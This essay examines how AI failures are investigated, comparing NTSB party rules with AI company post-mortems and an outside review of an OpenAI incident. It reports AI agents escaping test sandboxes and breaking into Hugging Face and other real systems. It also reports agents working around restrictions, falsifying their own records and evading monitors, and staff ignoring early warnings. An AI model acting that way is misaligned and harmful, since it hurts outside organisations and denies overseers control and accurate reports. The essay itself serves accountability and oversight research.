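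Parties kept out of the analysis can still lobby the board members who vote on the findings. In November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed in New York after a pilot's rudder movements overloaded the tail fin and it broke off. Airbus blamed the airline's pilot training, and the airline blamed the design of the rudder controls. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former NTSB chairman, said that intense pressure on board members from both companies had delayed the investigation but not changed its outcome. Yet the board, with two members dissenting, reordered the causes its staff had proposed, putting more emphasis on the rudder design and less on the training. The majority wanted the order to match the recommendations they were about to issue, which is a respectable reason. Nothing shows that lobbying decided the vote, but readers had no way to rule it out. An investigating body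 could avoid this doubt by banning private contact between parties and members about a case, or by publishing a record of it.

A party's efforts to influence a technical question can also fail. During the investigation of the 737 crash near Pittsburgh, Boeing argued that the aircraft was safe and opposed a redesign of its rudder controls. According to The Seattle Times, Boeing hoped a test would turn investigators' attention away from the rudder, but the test backfired and the NTSB blamed the rudder. Boeing's involvement did no lasting harm in that case because people with other interests also saw the result.

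### Tesla and Boeing lose their privileges

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X using the company's Autopilot system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla joined the investigation as a party and then published data about the crash. According to a letter from the NTSB (2018), its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on 6 April to explain the rules, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Within days the company issued another statement arguing that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. In the letter, the NTSB called the statement incomplete and speculative. Sumwalt revoked Tesla's party status on 11 April.

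Tesla said that it had withdrawn from the investigation. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) describes this as an attempt to pre-empt the removal that also left the company free to make its case in public. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla then accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety and promised to complain to Congress.

Tesla's statement turned out to be partly right. In February 2020 the NTSB found that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. It also found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier and that Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers' attention had contributed to the crash. Tesla had publicised the dead driver's role in the crash but omitted its product's. Preventing such selective accounts is the reason for making parties keep quiet until the analysis is complete.

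Boeing received a milder penalty. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. That June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details and her own analysis at a factory briefing. One of the NTSB's objections was that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who had worked on the panel. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party to the investigation, but cut off its access to information from the investigation, barred it from questioning other participants at an upcoming hearing, and said it would subpoena any records it needed. Boeing apologised. A year later the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers.

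The Boeing penalty is the better model for AI because Boeing lost its benefits but kept its duties. However, both companies lost privileges for disclosing too much, which is easy to detect. Withholding a document is much harder to detect and does more damage. The fines are also small. Under the 2022 rules, the maximum for violating several of the laws on NTSB investigations was $1,850.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

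The closest precedent for an AI investigation is the one into a fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had developed the driving software and was a party to the investigation.

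The NTSB's report of November 2019 explains how the software failed. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response by one second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving.

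Investigators could hardly have explained all this without the developer's data and help. But the NTSB still criticized Uber, even though the company was a party to the investigation. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety division at the time, and some months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

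Critics of the party system could reply that the main blame still fell on the least powerful person involved. Uber also had unusual reasons to cooperate, because it had suspended its tests and wanted to return to public roads. And the NTSB could not check everything itself. Uber reran the crash data through a revised version of its software and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, but only Uber could run that system, and it had an interest in showing that the fix worked.

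### Logs, models and secrets

Investigators have standard tools for reading an airliner's flight recorder, but after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to convert the car's data into usable form with Tesla's software. The NTSB continued to depend on Tesla after the company lost its party status in 2018. In a statement reprinted in *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018), the agency said it still expected Tesla to answer requests for data.

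Investigators may also need the developer's engineers to explain an AI agent's logs. They should copy the raw files before anyone interprets them, then have the engineers explain the format with an outside specialist present. Investigators can test the explanation by choosing a task, asking the developer to run the agent on it, and checking that the new log matches what they saw the agent do. This test would not reveal a log that the company had deleted, so investigators also need to know which systems normally keep records.

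If only the developer can run the model, its engineers can operate the computers while the investigators control the test. The investigators would choose the model version, the instructions and the number of repetitions, and keep every output. Repetition matters because an agent may fail in only one run out of fifty. If the company chose which runs to show, it could make the failure look much rarer or more common than it is.

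Trade secrets are easier to handle than companies tend to suggest. Under the NTSB's rules, a company marks each page it considers confidential. The NTSB can still publish the information if it needs it to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. A body investigating AI failures could adopt the same rule but withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack.

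Expulsion is a weaker threat against an AI developer. Reuters' *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018) noted that Tesla might lose early access to some of the investigators' information if it was removed. An AI developer already has most of the evidence, so expelling it could hurt the investigators more than the company. The NTSB can use subpoenas if that happens, but a voluntary AI body would need a contract, signed before it starts work, that obliges the developer to keep supplying data and staff even after being expelled.

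### Engineers from rival developers

To reduce dependence on the manufacturer, RAND proposed bringing in universities and government laboratories. This would meet part of the need in AI, but a handful of competing companies hold much of the experience of training and running the largest models. Under the NTSB's rule, an uninvolved rival could not be a party to an investigation, so an AI body that wanted help from the rival's engineers would have to write a different rule or give them another role.

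The investigating body should first use the organisations that qualify as parties, because their interests often conflict. In the invented Larkfield case, where an agent cancelled hospital drug orders after misreading a supplier's timeout message, the parties could include Larkfield, the hospitals, the supplier and the developer of the underlying model. Larkfield would want to show that the message was ambiguous, and the supplier that any competent agent would have understood it, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's account. But they may all avoid raising a weakness common to all AI agents, and only Larkfield and the model's developer would know much about training.

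A rival's engineers could fill that gap, but they would learn how a competitor trains its models and where its defences are weak. The NTSB may share one party's confidential information with the others, and promises only to protect it as far as possible. That is tolerable between an airline and an engine maker, which sell different products, but much less so between two AI developers. Exchanging commercially sensitive information could also expose the developers to action under competition law. The rival's bias is also hard to predict. The rival gains customers if the other company looks careless, but if its own models have the same flaw, it may prefer to blame one employee's mistake.

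Recusal, which the Cyber Safety Review Board used in its review of Microsoft, makes sense for someone with a vote. For technical help, an investigating body has less drastic options:

- It can ask rivals to run the same test on their own models and report the results, without showing them the failed company's files. This would also help show whether the flaw is peculiar to one product.
- It can borrow individual engineers, who would work only for the investigators, keep what they learn from their employers and stay off competing projects for a fixed period afterwards.
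- It can give a rival's specialist one narrow question and only the evidence needed to answer it, then ask a second specialist from another company the same question separately.

Asking rivals to test their own models is the cheapest of these options and exposes the fewest secrets, though a company might underreport its own failures. Borrowed engineers can do more, but they will probably return to a small industry where the company under investigation could be their next employer. A permanent body would eventually need enough of its own specialists to judge what these engineers tell it.

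## Judging a post-mortem that an AI company writes about itself

Developers investigate most AI failures themselves, so a post-mortem is often the only detailed account the public gets, and usually no outsider has checked the draft. AI companies adopted post-mortems from software engineering, which has its own conventions for writing them.

### The blameless post-mortem

Companies that run online services write a post-mortem after an outage, a loss of data or a fault that their monitoring missed. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes the practice. Someone who dealt with the failure usually writes the draft, which covers the timeline, the damage, the causes and the fixes, and names a person responsible for each fix. Senior engineers then check whether the explanation is deep enough and whether the fixes address the causes. Companies share most post-mortems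 only internally.

In a blameless post-mortem, the writers assume that everyone acted reasonably on the information they had. If an engineer wiped a database with a mistyped command, they ask why one command could do that much damage. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for this approach in a 2012 essay on the grounds that engineers who expect punishment hide the details colleagues need to prevent a repeat. Witnesses behave similarly when an accident investigator can recommend a prosecution.

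The method works best when the cause is in the software. The team can assign an engineer to fix a missing test, but it can't assign a task to the executive who decided to launch that week, and it may not want to question that person. Post-mortems tend to leave out commercial pressure for the same reason. They also tend to leave out earlier warnings, since mentioning one implies that somebody ignored it. The rule against blame doesn't require these omissions, because a writer can describe a decision, the reasons for it and the objections to it without condemning anyone, but it does give a company a respectable excuse for them.

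### Accounts of failures in 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said little more than that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of an outage.

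That successor, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. None of the tests required before launch measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company launched the update. OpenAI described this as "the wrong call" and promised that behaviour problems could block future launches.

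OpenAI's account is unusually candid, because it describes a management decision and the doubts that managers overrode. But OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 differed, according to The Decoder's summary. It reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, and that managers released it anyway because users came back to it more often. The warning may have come outside the formal testing, or OpenAI may have understated it.

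The same investigation, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's post-mortem does not mention these emails or discuss the company's aim of increasing use. In the Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a spokesperson defends tracking whether users return, on the grounds that it shows ChatGPT is useful. That may be true, but a reader could not have learned from the post-mortem that the question mattered.

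Anthropic's September 2025 post-mortem was closer to the traditional kind. Three infrastructure faults had intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse since early August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. The company admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company announced the causes on 12 September and published the post-mortem five days later.

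Many customers had suspected Anthropic of saving money by quietly serving a worse model. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of high demand, time of day or server load. This denial is more believable because the post-mortem describes three specific technical faults that explain the complaints without any cost-cutting. Still, customers had to trust Anthropic because they could not inspect its servers.

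xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published much shorter statements about its chatbot Grok. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions that had bypassed review. It did not name the person responsible or explain the motive. Nor did it mention that in February one of its founders had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A second such change within three months suggests weak controls more than a single rogue employee.

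In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had made the bot echo extremist posts by users. It also published some of the instructions involved, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI did not explain who had wanted a bot like that, or address Musk's public complaint in June that Grok was repeating the established media's views, which he had promised to change. The complaint doesn't prove that Musk caused the failure, but it was an obvious line of inquiry.

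| Account | Author and reviewers | Causes named | Causes not examined | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Signed "OpenAI"; no reviewers named | Combined training changes; missing tests; the decision to launch | Who made the decision; the aim of increasing use; the March emails | Behaviour can block a launch; more weight on testers' doubts; optional early trials |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | An engineer, Sam McAllister, according to snowan, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*; no outside reviewers | Three infrastructure faults; weak detection | Whether staffing or the pace of growth contributed | More sensitive tests, run continuously on the live service |
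| xAI, May 2025 | Unsigned; no reviewers named | An unauthorised change to instructions | Who made it and why; the similar change in February | Published instructions; stricter review; round-the-clock monitoring |
| xAI, July 2025 | Unsigned; no reviewers named | Outdated code and certain instructions | Who wanted the instructions; Musk's public demands | Removed the code; redesigned the system |

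### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own records for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

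Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which spared its partner from blame. It also listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all in its own favour. One was that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real.

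A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems as well as the operational one. The models seemed to have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also described organisational problems. By spring 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged over 10% of the tasks in use, and later found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from automated checks. It suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to the incidents. This account goes further than most post-mortems, but it leaves out who set the pace and whether anyone had argued for slowing down.

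On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July diagnosis. It had based that diagnosis on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and now wrote that it should not have been so sure of Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The investigators had since rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence in front of them. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop, which had looked reassuring in July, may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

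One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have made the same mistake as the July investigators. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when the investigators removed the reasoning.

Anthropic attributed the July error to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That is plausible, but outsiders probably helped it correct the error. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. The model had internet access by design in that test, so an accidentally open connection could not explain its actions. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator it had invited to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR had not yet reported, so it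 did not supply the new diagnosis, but preparing for its visit made Anthropic's internal work more thorough. The Gujarat auditors likewise seem to have become more careful once they knew that someone might check their readings.

The September account deserves more trust than the July one because it embarrassed Anthropic more and came with a published record of the worst incident, but it still needs careful reading. In the summary, Anthropic points out that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved much better than Mythos 5 in a simulation of the incident, taking severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82%. However, Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the eight models tested, and two older ones, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, took such actions in only 21% and 22% of runs. Some of these differences may be chance, and Anthropic itself warned against using the test to rank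 models precisely. The results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was an outlier than that the models are steadily improving. The company also found no single root cause in its training.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covered less serious events, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic presented it as part of the regular reporting on its models' behaviour that it had promised in September, and no single new disaster seems to have prompted it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic named "persistence" as the main cause, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. This resembles the recklessness described in September, but in more ordinary work.

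The instructions were also at fault. In the Philadelphia test, they prohibited making purchases and creating accounts, among other things, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Hoefer reports that in another case a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site in May and August. The August applications came after Anthropic had begun its July review and tightened its security tests, which suggests that the first remedies were too narrow.

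Anthropic withheld the affected organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, readers cannot ask the organisations whether the impact really was "minimal". The exception was Philadelphia's police, who checked their own records and confirmed that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

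### A law firm's review of OpenAI's board crisis

A company can also hire a law firm to investigate, which brings in outsiders, but the company still controls what they publish. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A special committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

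In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The board declared full confidence in Altman, who rejoined it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. According to Fortune (2024), the review found that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, which was the main thing an outsider would have wanted to know.

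There may be no full report to release. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned online summary, states that WilmerHale gave two directors oral briefings and wrote no report, and that people close to the inquiry thought OpenAI had designed it to limit transparency. This online summary appears to draw on a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), but it is weak evidence by itself. If it is right, nobody can compare OpenAI's own summary with WilmerHale's full findings.

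### What internal work is good for

A company's own employees can start investigating at once. Anthropic published its first account nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when other developers might still have been running tests with the same weakness. Employees also know the systems. The September experiments required the models, the complete records and people who understood both, and an outside team would have needed weeks of help to repeat them.

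The third advantage is candour, though mostly in documents that stay private. An internal post-mortem can include the launch deadline and the message in which somebody objected. Lawyers and press officers have good reasons to remove both before publication, since a plaintiff could use them. An outside investigator should therefore ask for the internal version as well as the public one, as the NTSB does when a party reviews its own procedures after an accident.

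The main objection to relying on internal investigations is that readers can't interpret their gaps. If a company's report does not mention commercial pressure, its investigators may have looked and found none, or they may never have asked. Publishing quickly can also spread mistakes. Anyone who read Anthropic's July account but missed the September correction still has the wrong diagnosis. Anthropic made that correction voluntarily, and a company that preferred its first answer could have left it in place.

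### Questions to ask of any post-mortem

- Who wrote it, and who reviewed the draft? Could any of the reviewers have objected publicly?
- How did the company find out? If a customer, a journalist or a rival's disclosure alerted it, the post-mortem should explain why its own monitoring did not.
- Who decided to launch the product or run the test, and what did they know at the time? Had anyone objected?
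- Was there a deadline, a competitor's launch or a target for growth? If the company denies commercial pressure, what evidence does it give?
- Which explanation would embarrass the company most, and what rules it out?
- Does a claim about why the model acted as it did rest only on the model's own explanation?
- How widely did the investigators search for similar cases, and what could their method have missed?
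- When the company says that things have improved, what is it comparing them with?
- Can anyone outside check the account, using published records or by asking the people affected?
- Do the remedies address every cause named, including decisions by managers? Did the company later report whether it had carried them out? Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions, and readers can do the same a few months after any post-mortem.
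- Has the company published an earlier account of the same failure? If the diagnosis changed, does it admit the error and explain what changed its mind?

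## Outside investigators admitted on the company's terms: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents separate exercises and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Many of the exercises had no legitimate solution. Some agents escaped the test environment, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to credentials and some internal data.

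Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and said so publicly the day after.

OpenAI then admitted investigators from the evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. The investigators did not work for OpenAI, but OpenAI decided what they could examine.

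### What the investigators could examine

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said on 28 July that a thorough investigation of such an incident would need outsiders who could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would ask how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

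The next day METR agreed to a narrower investigation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Two further invitations brought the total to six days.
- They took no fee, but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.
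- They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July.
- They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer had access to it either.
- They could request data and question staff, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could describe the terms of the investigation, and a statement at the front would say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report noting it.

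The agreement allowed the investigators to ask seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the benchmark, a public set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, had contributed to the behaviour. This was a reasonable question, though it also directed attention to a test that other people had designed. The benchmark had contributed, because agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat.

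METR's July proposal had also covered whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement excluded all three, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's response.

OpenAI said it chose the dates because a model first gained administrator control of an internal software repository on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR could not check the first claim, but its evidence supported the second. The dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they excluded the agents' earlier message boards, which went back to May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. In practice, almost all the material dated from 7 July or later.

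### How more transcripts changed the findings

The same three people studied the same failure with a growing collection of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigation therefore happened to vary what investigators could see, which the experiments on pollution auditors and expert witnesses did not do.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage | What the investigators could conclude |
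|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown at the time | Little with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant activity | How agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Agents responsible for well over 95% of the message board's activity | How the joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

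The estimates of coverage came from trying to trace messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI had also supplied a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. During the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the matching transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Because the search would have missed some transcripts, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

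Much of the gap is probably due to how OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts. It had searched for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, a sensible way to find dramatic moments but one likely to miss some participants. For the third visit, it used a broader rule, collecting transcripts from the two models' ExploitGym runs that mentioned the main message board during the week of the incident. When METR repeated its test, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more.

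The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the first covers messages about the attack and the second covers all messages. Many transcripts also had short gaps, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity itself. Even so, the improvement was large, and the last visit produced several findings that the earlier drafts had lacked:

- Agents had successfully falsified parts of their own activity records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false results. All the cases METR found were small tests and obvious to a reader who looked for them.
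- The investigators could work out which agents had written and read particular messages, and so reconstruct how large joint projects began and who organised them.
- "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers. The investigators had taken it for a stage of a project.
- The transcripts were nearly complete for the main message board, so the absence of an event from them now meant something.

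The final figures of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack also depend on the larger collection. A report published after the second visit could have been long and detailed and disclosed its gaps, but still missed the falsified records.

On 3 August METR asked OpenAI for broader data but said it was willing to publish without it, provided it could describe what was missing. OpenAI at first chose not to provide the data, saying it would take substantial time to assemble. After its own test confirmed how much was missing, OpenAI offered most of what METR wanted. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but METR had no right to the data, and a less willing company could have stopped at 285 transcripts.

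The investigators gained more time as well as more data, and by the third visit OpenAI was letting them process text with its models ten times as fast as at the start. The tracing test compared two collections that both came from OpenAI, so it would miss agents that had communicated only through some other channel. METR found evidence of other channels but thought they carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

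### An AI model that had taken part in the attack

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so three people could not read 1,300 of them. METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run the same model.

These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators missed some errors for a while and expected that others remained.

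The model's bias was harder to correct than its mistakes. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

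This affects some of the findings more than others. The 96 falsified transcripts are probably an undercount, since METR knew of cases the model had missed. The share of agents interested in tampering with their records was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks, calls for the most caution because it depends on a search that found little, by a model that tended to describe the agents charitably. OpenAI also reported little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, but it had access to the same records and drew partly on METR's work, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

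METR judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Investigators who use a model can measure how much it misses by hiding transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones. They can also have a model from a different developer read a sample. A company would be reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but a model with downloadable weights could run on the company's own computers. Someone should also read a random sample in full, because passages chosen by the model cannot reveal what it habitually overlooks. METR's investigators read some randomly chosen sections, along with many that the model had picked out.

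### The wish to be invited back

In the fifth footnote of its report, METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It did not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents, and it knew that its report might make developers less willing to bring in outsiders. METR says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

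The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem, although they wanted repeat fees. METR wants repeat access to material that donors can't supply, such as the transcripts of an unreleased OpenAI model. Money was probably a minor influence here, since $400,000 in credits is small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments over six months that METR reports on its *Updates* page.

It was honest of METR to disclose this, and few organisations would have. However, readers cannot correct for the effect, because METR does not identify which judgments changed. The numbers are probably the least affected, since OpenAI has the data and could dispute them. Tone and emphasis are easier to adjust without saying anything false, and the investigators revised both, along with the structure, in response to OpenAI feedback that went beyond redactions. The report also calls the exercise "an excellent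 precedent". That may be METR's sincere view, but readers should discount it.

The redactions seem to have been moderate. The private version quoted agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to the statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The public version disclosed far more than OpenAI did after its 2023 board crisis, when the company published only its own summary of a law firm's review.

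### What OpenAI's own report adds and omits

OpenAI read METR's drafts throughout August and used the investigation in its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Under the NTSB's rules for parties, OpenAI would have had to hand over its findings.

On management, OpenAI's report is more damaging than the outside one. It describes three occasions on which staff saw signs of trouble:

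- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of activity, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software repository. They took it offline and made changes, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

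OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. METR could not assess any of this under the terms of its investigation. The outside investigators explained the agents' behaviour, but only OpenAI has given an account of its own actions.

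That account leaves out the most awkward details. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. It does not explain what became of the May observation or whether anyone argued for stopping the test in June. It says a review of how it responds to such incidents is still under way. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also omits the exact prompt, any code and the agents' actual messages, some of which OpenAI had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Withholding code may be prudent, but the prompt would help readers judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was forbidden.

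The two reports also give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the exercises. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Guarding the answers more closely would not have removed that motive.

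OpenAI's and METR's accounts also seem to conflict on the records. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate the agents' recorded actions, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false results in 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant different logs, or if it meant that the steps leading up to each falsification were still visible. A joint review before publication might have resolved this.

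No one outside OpenAI checked some of its other claims. OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". METR could not investigate whether it was part of a wider pattern, although, according to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI also wrote that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, two researchers from METR and Redwood finished three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Their result does not refute OpenAI's claim about July, but it shows why a company's assurances about its own fixes need testing.

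### Objections and replies

US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI in August for the logs of the incident. OpenAI referred him to its own publications, the METR and Redwood report, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the maker of the software repository. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called this insufficient. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs, and that the dates excluded both the events in May and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

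He also listed open questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether, as reported, staff had disconnected monitoring in earlier tests, and how OpenAI had classified the models' risks before the test began. He sent a similar letter to Anthropic the same day.
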